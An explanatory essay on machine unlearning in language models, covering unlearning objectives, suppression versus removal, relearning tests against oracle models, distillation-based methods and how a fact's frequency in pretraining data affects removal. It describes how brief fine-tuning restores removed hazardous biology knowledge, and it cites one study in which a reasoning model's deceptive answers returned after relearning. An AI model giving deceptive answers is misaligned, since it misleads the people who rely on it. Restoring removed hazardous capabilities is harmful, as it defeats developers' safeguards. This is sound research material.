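# How pretraining data affects whether a model's capabilities can later be removed

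## What removing a capability means and how it is tested

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of documents, the training corpus. Each prediction error shifts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Along with grammar, facts and programming skill, the model acquires things that the developer may later want to remove, such as a private person's address, a copyrighted chapter, or laboratory knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen piece of knowledge or capability. How well this works depends partly on the method and partly on what the corpus contained and how often, which the developer settled well before any unlearning.

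The demand to remove data from trained models first came from data protection law. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces it to about 2016, when researchers and policymakers began to look for a way to honour the European Union's "right to be forgotten" in such models. Copyright and safety concerns came later. Deleting a record from a database is easy because it is stored in a known place, but training on one document slightly changes a great many of a model's parameters, and each parameter is affected by a great many documents. Bogen and colleagues see no clean way to find and delete what a model learned from one document.

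### Stages of training and repetition in the corpus

Developers train a model in stages. *Pretraining* is the first and by far the largest. *Midtraining*, also called annealing, is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that gives more weight to high-quality and specialised text. According to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), developers also adjust the learning rate, the size of each update, during this stage. *Post-training* covers everything afterwards: instruction tuning, refusal training, reinforcement learning and, usually, unlearning. The borders between stages are loose, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition.

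Pretraining used far more data than the later stages of training in Olmo 3, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI published in full. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, and a further 50 or 100 billion to train the model to handle long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts about 45 billion tokens of post-training, less than one per cent of the pretraining total. An unlearning run is typically a short piece of *fine-tuning*, meaning further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It has to counteract text that may have appeared anywhere in the model's trillions of training tokens, possibly many times.

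Text in a web crawl is normally repeated many times, because crawlers revisit the same sites, sites copy each other's pages, and every page of a site carries the same header and footer. After a first round of cleaning, Ettinger and colleagues had 38.7 billion web documents, of which 67 per cent were exact copies. Of the 12.8 billion that remained, 23 per cent were near-copies. A last pass removed repeated strings of 500 bytes or more, which cut another 14 per cent of the text. In all, the team discarded three quarters of the documents. They then deliberately restored some repetition, with up to seven copies of the pages that a quality classifier ranked highest, because this gave better models than using each good page once.

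Deduplication of this kind compares strings, so it misses paraphrases. The date of a treaty may appear in an encyclopedia, a textbook, a pub quiz and a travel blog that mentions it in passing. Midtraining can add more versions. For example, the Olmo 3 mix includes 3 billion tokens of machine-written questions and answers made from Wikipedia. Anyone who wants to remove the date will probably collect the documents that are plainly about the treaty and miss the travel blog. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that an easy-to-assemble forget dataset can omit records that contributed to what the model learned.

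### The unlearning objective

Most methods need two datasets. The *forget set* stands for what the model should lose and the *retain set* for what it should keep. Starting from the trained parameters, the developer looks for new parameters θ that make a weighted sum small. In the form that Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, use, it is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\left[\ell_{f}(x;\theta)\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}}\left[\ell_{r}(x;\theta)\right]$$

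The forget loss ℓ<sub>f</sub> is low when the model does badly on the forget set, though methods define "badly" differently. The retain loss ℓ<sub>r</sub> is low when the model still does well on the retain set. The number α sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. If α is too small, the model's general performance collapses, and if it is too large, the target capability remains. The two aims don't conflict at every setting. In one experiment that Xu and colleagues review, raising the retain weight at first improved both forgetting and general performance, and only later made forgetting worse. Some methods add a third term that penalises the model for moving far from the original.

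*Gradient ascent* is the oldest and simplest choice of forget loss. Ordinary training lowers −log π<sub>θ</sub>(y|x), where π<sub>θ</sub>(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to text y after prompt x. Gradient ascent flips the sign and lowers log π<sub>θ</sub>(y|x) on the forget set. This quantity has no lower bound. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that the updates do not shrink even after the model has stopped predicting the unwanted text, so the parameters keep changing without helping it forget. General performance soon drops to zero and the output turns to gibberish.

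*Preference-based losses* fix this by adapting a technique that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps only the worse answers. With r for the ratio of the text's current probability to its probability under the original model, the loss is

$$\ell_{f} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

The gradient of the NPO loss gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2r<sup>β</sup>/(1 + r<sup>β</sup>). That factor is 1 at the start, when r = 1, and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.02 once a passage is a hundred times less probable. As β approaches zero, the factor stays at 1 and the method becomes gradient ascent. The difference showed on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth of the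 data, while NPO gave reasonable results when forgetting half. A later variant, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model and divides the text's log-probability by its length.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains on the model's internal activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, rather than directly on its output probabilities. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives the current form. The loss on forget-set text is the squared distance between the activations at a chosen layer and a random vector of fixed size. The loss on retain-set text is the squared distance between the new activations and the original model's. Training therefore scrambles the activations for text on the unwanted subject and should leave those for other text as they were. The method comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), whose first version steered the activations along a direction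 computed by contrasting prompts about novices with prompts about experts. Its retain set was ordinary Wikipedia text. Retain sets closer to the unwanted subject worked less well, apparently because they retaught what the forget loss was meant to remove.

### A passage, a body of knowledge, a propensity

Papers use the word "unlearning" for at least three different jobs, and a result on one may say little about the others.

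A *memorised passage* is a particular text, such as a news article, that the model can reproduce word for word. Here the developer can name the documents to remove and could in principle retrain the model without them. A model may stop reproducing an article's sentences but still recall its facts, so MUSE, a benchmark built from books and news, scores verbatim memorisation separately from knowledge of the text's content.

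A *body of knowledge*, such as virology or the plots of a series of novels, has no such clear boundary. It is scattered across many documents, and the forget set is only a sample of it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) say that their forget set illustrates an unwanted capability and need not come from the training data. Somebody also has to decide where the subject ends, because no dataset settles that. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. A model can also rebuild some of what it never saw. Bogen and colleagues point out that leaving every copyrighted picture of Spiderman out of the training data would not guarantee that the model couldn't draw something like Spiderman.

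A *propensity* is a tendency to behave in some way, such as writing toxic text. A model can recognise an insult and explain why it offends while almost never producing one. Because the rate of insults can fall without any knowledge being removed from the parameters, searching for leftover knowledge is mostly irrelevant. The relevant measures are how often the behaviour occurs and how easily someone can bring it back.

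Yoon and colleagues propose reserving the term "machine unlearning" for cases where a developer specifies the exact training data to delete and the resulting model is indistinguishable from one retrained without that data. They would call everything else suppression, editing, obfuscation or alignment. The field shows no sign of giving up the broader usage, but the complaint behind the proposal is sound, because evidence that a method stops a model from reciting an article doesn't show that the method can remove the model's knowledge of virology.

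### Suppression, removal and the evidence for each

*Suppressed* knowledge is hidden but returns after a little training, while *removed* knowledge must be learned again almost from scratch. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal exactly, using questions whose answers nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the other answer had been true, the training data would have been different, and so would the trained parameters. Removal is complete when the parameters *after* unlearning no longer depend on which answer was true, which means the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) between the unlearned parameters U(θ) and the answer Y is zero.

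Nobody can compute that quantity for a real model, so only tests can show whether knowledge has been removed. The name of a method doesn't reveal whether it removes knowledge or suppresses it. *SoK* (2025), a survey that sorts methods by intention, lists gradient ascent among those meant to remove knowledge, whereas Yoon and colleagues classify it as suppression.

The easiest test is to ask the model direct questions and count its wrong answers. This can produce results that look impressive. The first version of RMU lowered one model's score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test, from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, where guessing scores 25. But a model that replies "I don't know" to every question also gets a perfect score for forgetting. A model that had never seen the data would still get some answers partly right from general knowledge, so a lower score doesn't always mean that a model is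 closer to never having seen the data.

*Loss on relevant text* is the average of −log probability over the tokens of a passage. It can detect knowledge too weak to produce the right answer to a multiple-choice question. However, gradient ascent directly increases this loss, so a high value may not mean that the knowledge is gone. A loss far above that of a model that never saw the text is itself a sign of something unusual.

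*Rephrased questions* test whether the method stopped the model from giving a fact or only blocked one way of asking for it. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that simple rewording, or putting five worked examples in the prompt, could raise accuracy more than tenfold after unlearning. Failing to find a phrasing that works is only weak evidence that the fact is gone, because an untried phrasing might still retrieve it.

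In the *relearning test*, the tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on text about the removed subject and measures how much training it takes to recover the knowledge. This measurement is hard to interpret alone. If accuracy recovers after a hundred steps, the knowledge may have been hidden in the model, or it may just be easy to learn. Deeb and Roger consider the lack of a baseline the main fault of earlier relearning tests. An *oracle model*, trained from scratch without the unwanted data, provides that baseline. The tester gives it the same fine-tuning, and if the unlearned model recovers the knowledge much faster than the oracle model learns it, the difference must come from something left in the unlearned model's parameters.

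Oracles have limits too. Each one requires a full training run, so most are small; Lee and colleagues used oracles with 100 million parameters. Two oracles trained on the same data also differ by chance, so *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares unlearned models with a population of retrained ones. Finally, an oracle can learn what it is supposed to lack if the filter misses relevant text, such as the travel blog that mentions the treaty.

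Deeb and Roger partly avoid the problem by choosing facts that are independent of one another, fine-tuning on some and testing on the rest. Suppose a corpus describes fifty fictional composers and gives each a birthplace that a reader couldn't guess from anything else about them. A developer runs gradient ascent on these birthplaces, and afterwards the model names the wrong town for all fifty, so it passes a test of direct questions. A tester then fine-tunes it on the correct birthplaces of forty composers and asks about the other ten. The model gets eight right, while an oracle model, trained on the same corpus without the composers and then fine-tuned on the same forty birthplaces, gets none.

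The forty birthplaces used for fine-tuning did not contain the ten test answers, so the model's eight correct answers must have come from its parameters. Gradient ascent had made the model less likely to answer this kind of question correctly, but it had not removed the towns from the parameters, and training on forty correct answers was enough to reverse the change. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a passage from earlier work that calls such a change a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain underneath. If the tester had fine-tuned on all fifty birthplaces, the test would have compared how quickly each model came to answer correctly, with perhaps ten steps for the unlearned model and several hundred for the oracle.

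Even with the same method, forget set and test, whether the birthplaces come back may depend on any of several properties of the corpus, all fixed before anyone tries to remove anything. These include how many documents mention each composer, whether those documents are exact copies or reworded, whether they come at the start or end of pretraining, whether a model wrote them, and whether a filter caught most of them but missed a few.

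## Why unlearned knowledge returns, and what distillation changes

The fictional composers' birthplaces may have come back because gradient ascent is a poor method, which could explain the result. It trains the model to give wrong answers about the composers, and a model that had never been trained on them would not behave that way. A better method would train the model to match the oracle's behaviour directly. Lee and colleagues tested the best case, in which the match is complete, and found that much of the unlearned knowledge could still be recovered.

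### Matching the oracle's outputs

Lee and colleagues pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean, with Korean as the capability to remove. They also trained an oracle with the same architecture on only the English half. They used the oracle as a perfect target so that the result would not depend on the quality of any particular unlearning method, although a developer who had such an oracle would simply use it.

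They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions on both English and Korean text, by lowering the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. With p(v) for the probability that the oracle gives to token v as the next token, and q(v) for the probability from the model in training, the divergence at each position is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

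The divergence is a sum over the whole vocabulary, and it is zero only when the two models give every possible next token the same probability. This is a much stricter requirement than giving the same answers. The divergence fell almost to zero. Lee and colleagues also trained a second, randomly initialized student on the same target.

The researchers then ran the relearning test on all three models, fine-tuning each for 500 steps on about eight million tokens of Korean. They repeated it at ten learning rates and kept the fastest recovery at each point. The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it. The student that started from random parameters took about as long as the oracle.

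The second student helps rule out the possibility that the bilingual model's head start came from imperfect copying that left some trace of Korean in its outputs. Both students copied the same oracle until almost no difference remained, but only the bilingual model started from parameters already trained on Korean.

The arithmetic experiment gave the same result. The original model trained on English text, equations and word problems, and the goal was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The oracle trained on extra English text instead of multiplication and division. After both were trained to match the oracle's outputs, the original model regained multiplication and division quickly, while the randomly initialized student learned them about as slowly as the oracle.

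This is possible because many settings of the parameters produce the same outputs, and fine-tuning acts on the parameters. In a simple network, doubling the weights leading into a unit and halving the weights leading out of it leaves the outputs unchanged but alters how the next training step moves the network. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses such symmetries to show that recovery speed can vary while the information in the parameters stays fixed. It also constructs a case in which a model that was never trained on a dataset can still learn it in a single step.

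The Korean experiment measures relearning speed, which is different from how much information the model stored. Something in the bilingual model's parameters made Korean quick to learn. It may have been knowledge of Korean words and grammar, or only internal features that suit Korean, and fine-tuning on Korean text can't show which. The distinction may not matter much to a developer about to publish a model's weights, since either way someone else can restore the capability with little training.

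### Distilling into a fresh network

*Distillation* means training a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. The results from the slow-learning student suggested that distillation could also help with unlearning. If training on outputs copies a model's behaviour without copying its parameters, a developer without an oracle could unlearn a model by ordinary means and distil the result into a new network. Lee and colleagues call this Unlearn-and-Distill.

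They made three teachers, each with a different unlearning method. The methods were gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set; maximum entropy (MaxEnt), which pushes the model towards giving every token equal probability on forget-set text; and RMU, the activation-scrambling method. They then distilled each teacher into a randomly initialized student of the same size, using the original pretraining text, including the Korean, for as many steps as the original pretraining.

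MaxEnt produced the cleanest teacher. It raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, about the loss of a uniform guess over a vocabulary of Gemma's size, and the loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. Gradient difference pushed the Korean loss above 30 at every setting tried, far worse than uniform guessing. In both the language and the arithmetic experiments, the distilled students relearned substantially more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to the oracle. A teacher whose predictions on Korean text contain no useful information can't pass much Korean on to its student, although a teacher's outputs can reveal more of what it learned than they appear to.

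RMU performed poorly on arithmetic. Before unlearning, the model answered about 87 per cent of problems correctly, both in addition and subtraction and in multiplication and division. MaxEnt kept accuracy on addition and subtraction at 80 per cent and cut accuracy on multiplication and division to 1.3 per cent. With RMU, the figures were 62 and 6.8 per cent. The student distilled from the RMU model resisted relearning better than that model did, but much less well than the oracle. A student inherits its teacher's trade-offs, including damage to abilities that the developer wanted to keep.

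### UNDO: paying for part of the robustness

Unlearn-and-Distill costs about as much as pretraining again. To make it cheaper, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model instead of discarding it, then repair it by distillation. They call this UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The damaged student starts from

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

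where θ<sub>suppressed</sub> stands for the unlearned model's parameters and N for random noise of the sort used to start a new network. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model goes, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 the model is untouched, and with α = β = 1 it is a fresh random network. In most runs β was 0.1, so at α = 0.6 the student began with 40 per cent of each old parameter plus a little noise. The noise turned out to matter much less than the shrinking. Distillation continued until the student had regained 95 per cent of its teacher's performance on the retain set, or had gone once through the pretraining data.

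The researchers score robustness on a scale from 0 (plain unlearning) to 1 (an oracle). Suppose that after relearning, the plainly unlearned model gets 80 per cent of multiplication problems right, the oracle 20 and the UNDO model 35. The UNDO model has closed 45 points of the 60-point gap between the other two, so it scores 0.75. On Korean, the score rose roughly in line with the compute used, and even α = 0.2 gave a visible benefit. On arithmetic, the score improved little when α was below 0.55.

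At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of the oracle with 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires deciding whether to keep each document. The saving on labels seems more reliable to me than the saving on compute.

 

The compute figure includes only training steps, but every distillation step also needs a forward pass through the teacher. By the usual rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about a third as much compute as a training step, so a teacher the same size as the student would bring the total to between 80 and 107 per cent of the compute needed for retraining.

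Lee and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, using Google's public model Gemma-2-2B and the biology and cybersecurity questions from the WMDP benchmark. UNDO again slowed relearning, but it lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, by 4.88 per cent on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off between robustness and general performance. Repair restored most of the model's general performance only when the damage was light. At α = 0.25, the repaired model scored 49 per cent on MMLU, compared with 55 per cent originally. At α = 0.6, the setting that had worked for Korean, it scored 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing.

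The researchers blame too little repair. At α = 0.6, the Korean model had needed about 35 per cent of its pretraining corpus to recover, whereas they could train Gemma on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015 per cent of the two trillion used in its pretraining. That explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by running the full repair on a model of this kind. The small experiments were also unusually tidy, since half of the language model's corpus was Korean and Korean is easy to tell from English. The WMDP forget and retain texts differed in so many incidental ways that unlearning could target the wrong differences, so the team first had to rewrite both as questions and answers.

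### Facts from pretraining and facts added later

Deeb and Roger had found the same fragility a year earlier for facts rather than whole capabilities. The composers example follows their design. They used sets of facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and split each set into five groups of 157, four for fine-tuning and one for testing. The *recovery rate* is the unlearned model's accuracy on the test group after fine-tuning on the other four, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning.

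The recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until it wrecked the model's general performance, with accuracy on the retain questions down to 25 per cent, most of the dates still came back.

Deeb and Roger also tested facts that entered the model later, through fine-tuning. They invented people with random birth years, fine-tuned the model on them and then tried to remove the facts. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but fell below 35 per cent for the other two methods. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They tested only one such dataset, so the size of the gap is uncertain. TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, also adds its facts by fine-tuning. As a result, an oracle takes little compute to train, but unlearning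 may look more durable than it would be for pretrained knowledge.

### Which changes relearning reverses

Work from 2026 offers two explanations of why so little fine-tuning is enough. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, recorded a Llama model's internal activations on forget-set text and sorted the directions in which they varied. A few directions, shared by many texts, accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed those, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of the change. In their simplified model, the share restored along direction k after T steps is

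$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where σ<sub>k</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to restore. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the high-variance directions from the loss so that unlearning has to work through the others.

On WMDP-Bio, where the original model scored 64.0 per cent, RMU lowered accuracy to 26.7, and Deeb and Roger's test brought it back to 49.8. The best combination with MCU lowered accuracy to 22.8, and the test raised it to 26.4, which is close to guessing. This combination left the MMLU score almost unchanged. Much of the improvement over RMU came from an older technique in the combination, which removes the dominant directions from each gradient update. With the same combination minus MCU, accuracy recovered to 29.7.

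These are the strongest results on pretrained facts, but the test may overstate how well the method works. Deeb and Roger warn that fine-tuning on some facts may fail to expose others if each fact is hidden in a separate part of the model. Xiao and colleagues describe their low-variance directions as storing information specific to individual samples. A score near guessing could therefore mean either that MCU removed the facts or that it hid each one separately.

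*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) looks at individual weights instead. A training step moves a weight only if the training text activates the input that feeds it. So if a weight matters for forgotten text but ordinary text doesn't activate its input, a change to that weight should survive ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's method, Forget-Retain Pruning, sets such weights to zero. The table gives its results for a one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, measured by *extraction strength*, which is high when the model can complete a forgotten answer from a short opening.

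| Model | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on retain text | After fine-tuning on forget and retain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.104 |

Pruning comes nearest to the oracle, but the pruned model's general utility score was only 0.384, against 0.596 for the oracle. The middle column is more worrying for anyone who publishes a model. The retain text contains none of the forgotten answers, so a customer who fine-tunes the model for some innocent purpose could undo the unlearning by accident. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around this problem, with relearning texts that range from loosely related material to meaningless filler. Existing methods did much worse on it than on the original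 benchmarks, and plain gradient ascent often matched or beat newer methods.

### How long the newer methods hold

Unlearning can at best make relearning as slow as first learning, because even a model never trained on Korean will learn it from enough Korean text. Most methods from 2026 only delay recovery. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) restricts unlearning to the components that most affect the unwanted answers. This lowered Qwen3-8B's score on WMDP-Bio from 64.8 to 37.8 per cent. Gradient ascent removed about as much knowledge but kept only 87.4 per cent of the model's general performance, compared with 95.8 per cent for the restricted method. The restricted method also consistently slowed relearning, though enough fine-tuning still restored part of the capability.

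*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a protection to NPO. After relearning on 60 samples, accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 63 per cent with NPO alone and 36 per cent with the protection. Propensities can also return abruptly. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), a hardened version of the reasoning model QwQ gave deceptive answers about 4 per cent of the time after relearning on ten examples and about 84 per cent of the time after twenty-five.

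A good forgetting score is a poor guide to whether knowledge will return or how much the model has changed internally. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method that far outperformed NPO when an AI judge graded its forgetting on TOFU, but its forgetting also weakened after one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) compared twelve methods and found that those with similar forgetting scores could produce very different internal changes. On a Llama model, three of the methods shifted the paper's measure of parameter sensitivity on the forget text by less than 0.1 per cent, while RMU shifted it by 7 per cent.

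A few results do approach the oracle. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), a model unlearned with a variant of NPO that has a different update rule stayed close to the oracle throughout relearning, but the relearning used only a tenth of the forget set. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) used the whole forget set. Models unlearned with its method relearned more slowly than those unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, but faster than a retrained model. Both experiments used small forget sets containing the kind of knowledge that fine-tuning can add and remove. Nobody has matched an oracle under prolonged relearning of hazardous knowledge that a large model learned in pretraining.

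According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but the best defences tested by other teams have lasted only several hundred steps. The units differ, since one step can use many examples, but the paper still treats the gap as real. It suggests that running such defences for longer, or during pretraining, might help.

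*DETER* (2026) suppresses the unwanted subject during pretraining, then counts how many tokens of biomedical text the model needs to match an ordinary model's loss. Relearning was substantially harder than after unlearning a finished model, and also harder than after filtering alone. The method did limited damage to the abilities the developers wanted to keep.

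## Frequent facts are harder to unlearn than rare ones

One fact may appear millions of times in a web corpus and another only once, yet most unlearning methods treat every item in the forget set alike. Krishnan and colleagues tested whether a fact's frequency affects unlearning. They set the frequency themselves in an experiment on invented people and counted it in a second experiment on real facts.

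### Ten thousand invented biographies

Each of the 10,000 invented people had a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city, all chosen at random. A six-sentence biography stated these details, with 50 possible wordings for each sentence. The researchers also wrote one question per detail, such as which company the person worked for.

They put half the people in a retain group and divided the rest about equally among a frequent group, a rare group and a group for measuring side effects. The frequent group's biographies appeared ten times as often, with newly sampled wording each time. They trained the models on everyone's biographies but only on questions about the retain group. To answer a question about anyone else, a model had to use what it learned from the biographies, much as a chatbot answers questions about text from its pretraining.

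The four models used the GPT-2 design and had between 20 million and 210 million parameters. By the end of training they completed biographies almost perfectly and scored about 80 per cent on questions they had never seen, as measured by ROUGE-L, which counts how many words an answer shares with the correct one, in order. The models reached that level sooner on the frequent group's questions, but the groups' final scores were close.

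The researchers then unlearned one detail at a time, using the target group's questions as the forget set and the retain group's questions as the retain set. Neither set contained any biographies.

### Wrong answers and correct completions

When the researchers unlearned employers in the smallest model, scores on the target questions fell below 20 per cent for both frequent and rare facts. But when they gave the model the start of a biography and let it fill in the employer, it kept about 20 points more accuracy for the frequent facts than for the rare ones.

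This gap is evidence of suppression. The employers were picked at random from a list of 500 large companies, so a model can't reliably complete the sentence unless its parameters still connect the person with the company. If the same model names the wrong company when asked directly, unlearning has blocked one way of retrieving the fact but left the fact in place. Part of the damage was to question answering in general, since even for people in the side-effects group, whom unlearning didn't target, question scores fell by 25 per cent and biography completion by only 10.

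A failed completion is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The rare group's lower score could mean that the facts were gone, or that the suppression had spread from questions to biographies. Krishnan and colleagues ran no relearning test, so their result shows that frequent facts are harder to suppress across different prompts, but not that unlearning removed the rare ones.

The frequency gap appeared at every model size. Larger models answered the target questions just as badly as smaller ones but retained more of the biographies, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that complete removal gets harder with scale. However, they unlearned the two larger models with less than half the learning rate of the smaller ones and a heavier retain weight, and these gentler updates might also have left more of the biographies intact.

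The frequency gap appeared with gradient ascent and SimNPO but not with refusal training, which trains the model to answer the target questions with "I don't know". Completion accuracy stayed at or above 98 per cent for both groups, so there was almost no forgetting to compare. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the model simply memorised the reply, because the phrase had never occurred in its pretraining data. A model trained on web text has seen the phrase many times and might behave differently.

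### Counting real facts in Dolma

The second experiment used OLMo-7B, a model whose pretraining corpus, Dolma, is public. Marius Mosbach, one of the researchers, explains in Ai2's *Machine unlearning with Olmo* (2025) that the team needed a model good enough that they could measure damage to it, with training data they could search. For each fact, they counted how often the subject and the answer occurred within 200 tokens of each other. They made the model unlearn either the frequent or the rare group and used the middle group as the retain set. The table gives the median count in each group.

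| Questions | Rare | Middle | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 202,202 | 1,749,344 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 7,435 | 21,362 |
| Mixed Wikipedia questions | 226 | 1,940 | 185,913 |

"Rare" is relative here, since a typical rare capital has more mentions than a typical fact in the middle group of mixed questions. The counts are also rough. *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice* is classed as a rare book, with 128 matches, because few documents give the play's full title close to the words "William Shakespeare", even though OLMo presumably knows who wrote it. Errors like this should blur the difference between the groups, so the difference that still appeared is more convincing.

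The researchers tested the unlearned models with reworded questions and with a true/false test, which showed a question with its correct answer and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False". On both tests, scores fell further for rare facts than for frequent ones, whether the questions were about capitals, books or a mix of subjects. When general performance dropped by the same amount, answers about frequent facts worsened less than answers about rare ones. Even where answers about frequent facts got substantially worse, the true/false score stayed at 99 per cent or above, so the model could recognise an answer that it no longer gave.

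The true/false test uses only correct answers, so a model that always prefers "True" would get a perfect score. One of the ten worked examples in the prompt is also mislabelled, with "No" marked as a false answer to whether sharks are mammals. The lower scores for rare facts show that the test detects something, but I wouldn't treat 99 per cent as a measure of how much knowledge survived.

The measures of side effects also disagreed. Open-ended question answering got worse as unlearning went on, but scores on short versions of two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag, did not decline, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks would have missed the damage. As the researchers searched for usable settings, OLMo collapsed more often than it forgot effectively.

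### Whether frequency is the cause

The biographies give better evidence of causation because their details were random, so people in the frequent group were not more famous or easier to guess. But the frequent group's biographies also came in about ten wordings per person, while the rare group's came in one. The completion test used freshly drawn wordings, so having seen more wordings in training might have helped the model complete a new one after unlearning. Adding a group with ten identical copies of each biography would have separated the effect of frequency from that of varied wording. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) studies the effect of wording directly, using datasets that vary how they first present a fact to the model.

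With OLMo there are more alternatives. The model probably knew the frequent facts better to begin with, and this alone could slow gradient ascent. If p is the model's probability for the correct token and z the raw score from which it computes that probability, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

When the model assigns a fact a probability of 0.9, the initial push on its score is 0.1. At 0.999 the push is 0.001, a hundred times smaller. Common optimisers rescale their updates, which would reduce this difference, but a fact with a probability near 1 may still start to change later than a less probable one.

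Frequent facts are also better connected to other facts. A model trained on text about Paris learns about its river, museums and football club as well as its status as a capital. The test set in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) deliberately covers less prominent subjects, such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, partly because the corpus connects them less densely to other things. *GONE* (2026) reports that commonsense relations were much harder to unlearn than specific facts from Wikidata, a public database, so the kind of fact also affects how hard it is to unlearn.

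But the effect of a fact's connections to other knowledge can depend on the unlearning method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, 2025) compared how closely facts were tied to the rest of a model's knowledge with how well the model could still recall them after unlearning. With one method, recall was higher for better-connected facts (correlations of 0.16 to 0.33). With gradient ascent plus a penalty for drifting from the original model, it was lower (−0.14 to −0.25). These correlations are weak, but they make it unlikely that connectedness has one fixed effect that explains the OLMo result.

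### Popular facts in UNLamb

Later studies have mostly used popularity as a stand-in for frequency, because few models have a searchable training corpus. In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) built UNLamb, a set of 11,600 questions ranked by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. They fine-tuned each model on all the questions, then unlearned either the most popular or the least popular tenth.

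The result replicated fairly clearly in Google's Gemma 7B. Gradient ascent lowered the score on rare facts from 46 to 25 per cent, but on popular facts only from 91 to 85. In Llama 3.1 8B, which facts were harder to unlearn depended on the method. Gradient difference lowered the score on rare facts from 97 to 85 per cent and hardly changed the score on popular ones. Gradient ascent affected popular facts more, leaving them at 19 per cent and rare ones at 63.

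The team still counts popular facts as harder to unlearn, because removing them did more damage to what the model was meant to retain. The retain score was 41 per cent after gradient ascent on popular facts, compared with 87 per cent after gradient ascent on rare ones. That comparison exaggerates the difference, since the model had also forgotten many more of the popular facts. For every ten points of forgetting, gradient ascent lowered the retain score by 3.6 points for rare facts and 7.2 for popular ones. With NPO, the drops were almost equal, at 2.6 points for rare facts and 2.7 for popular ones.

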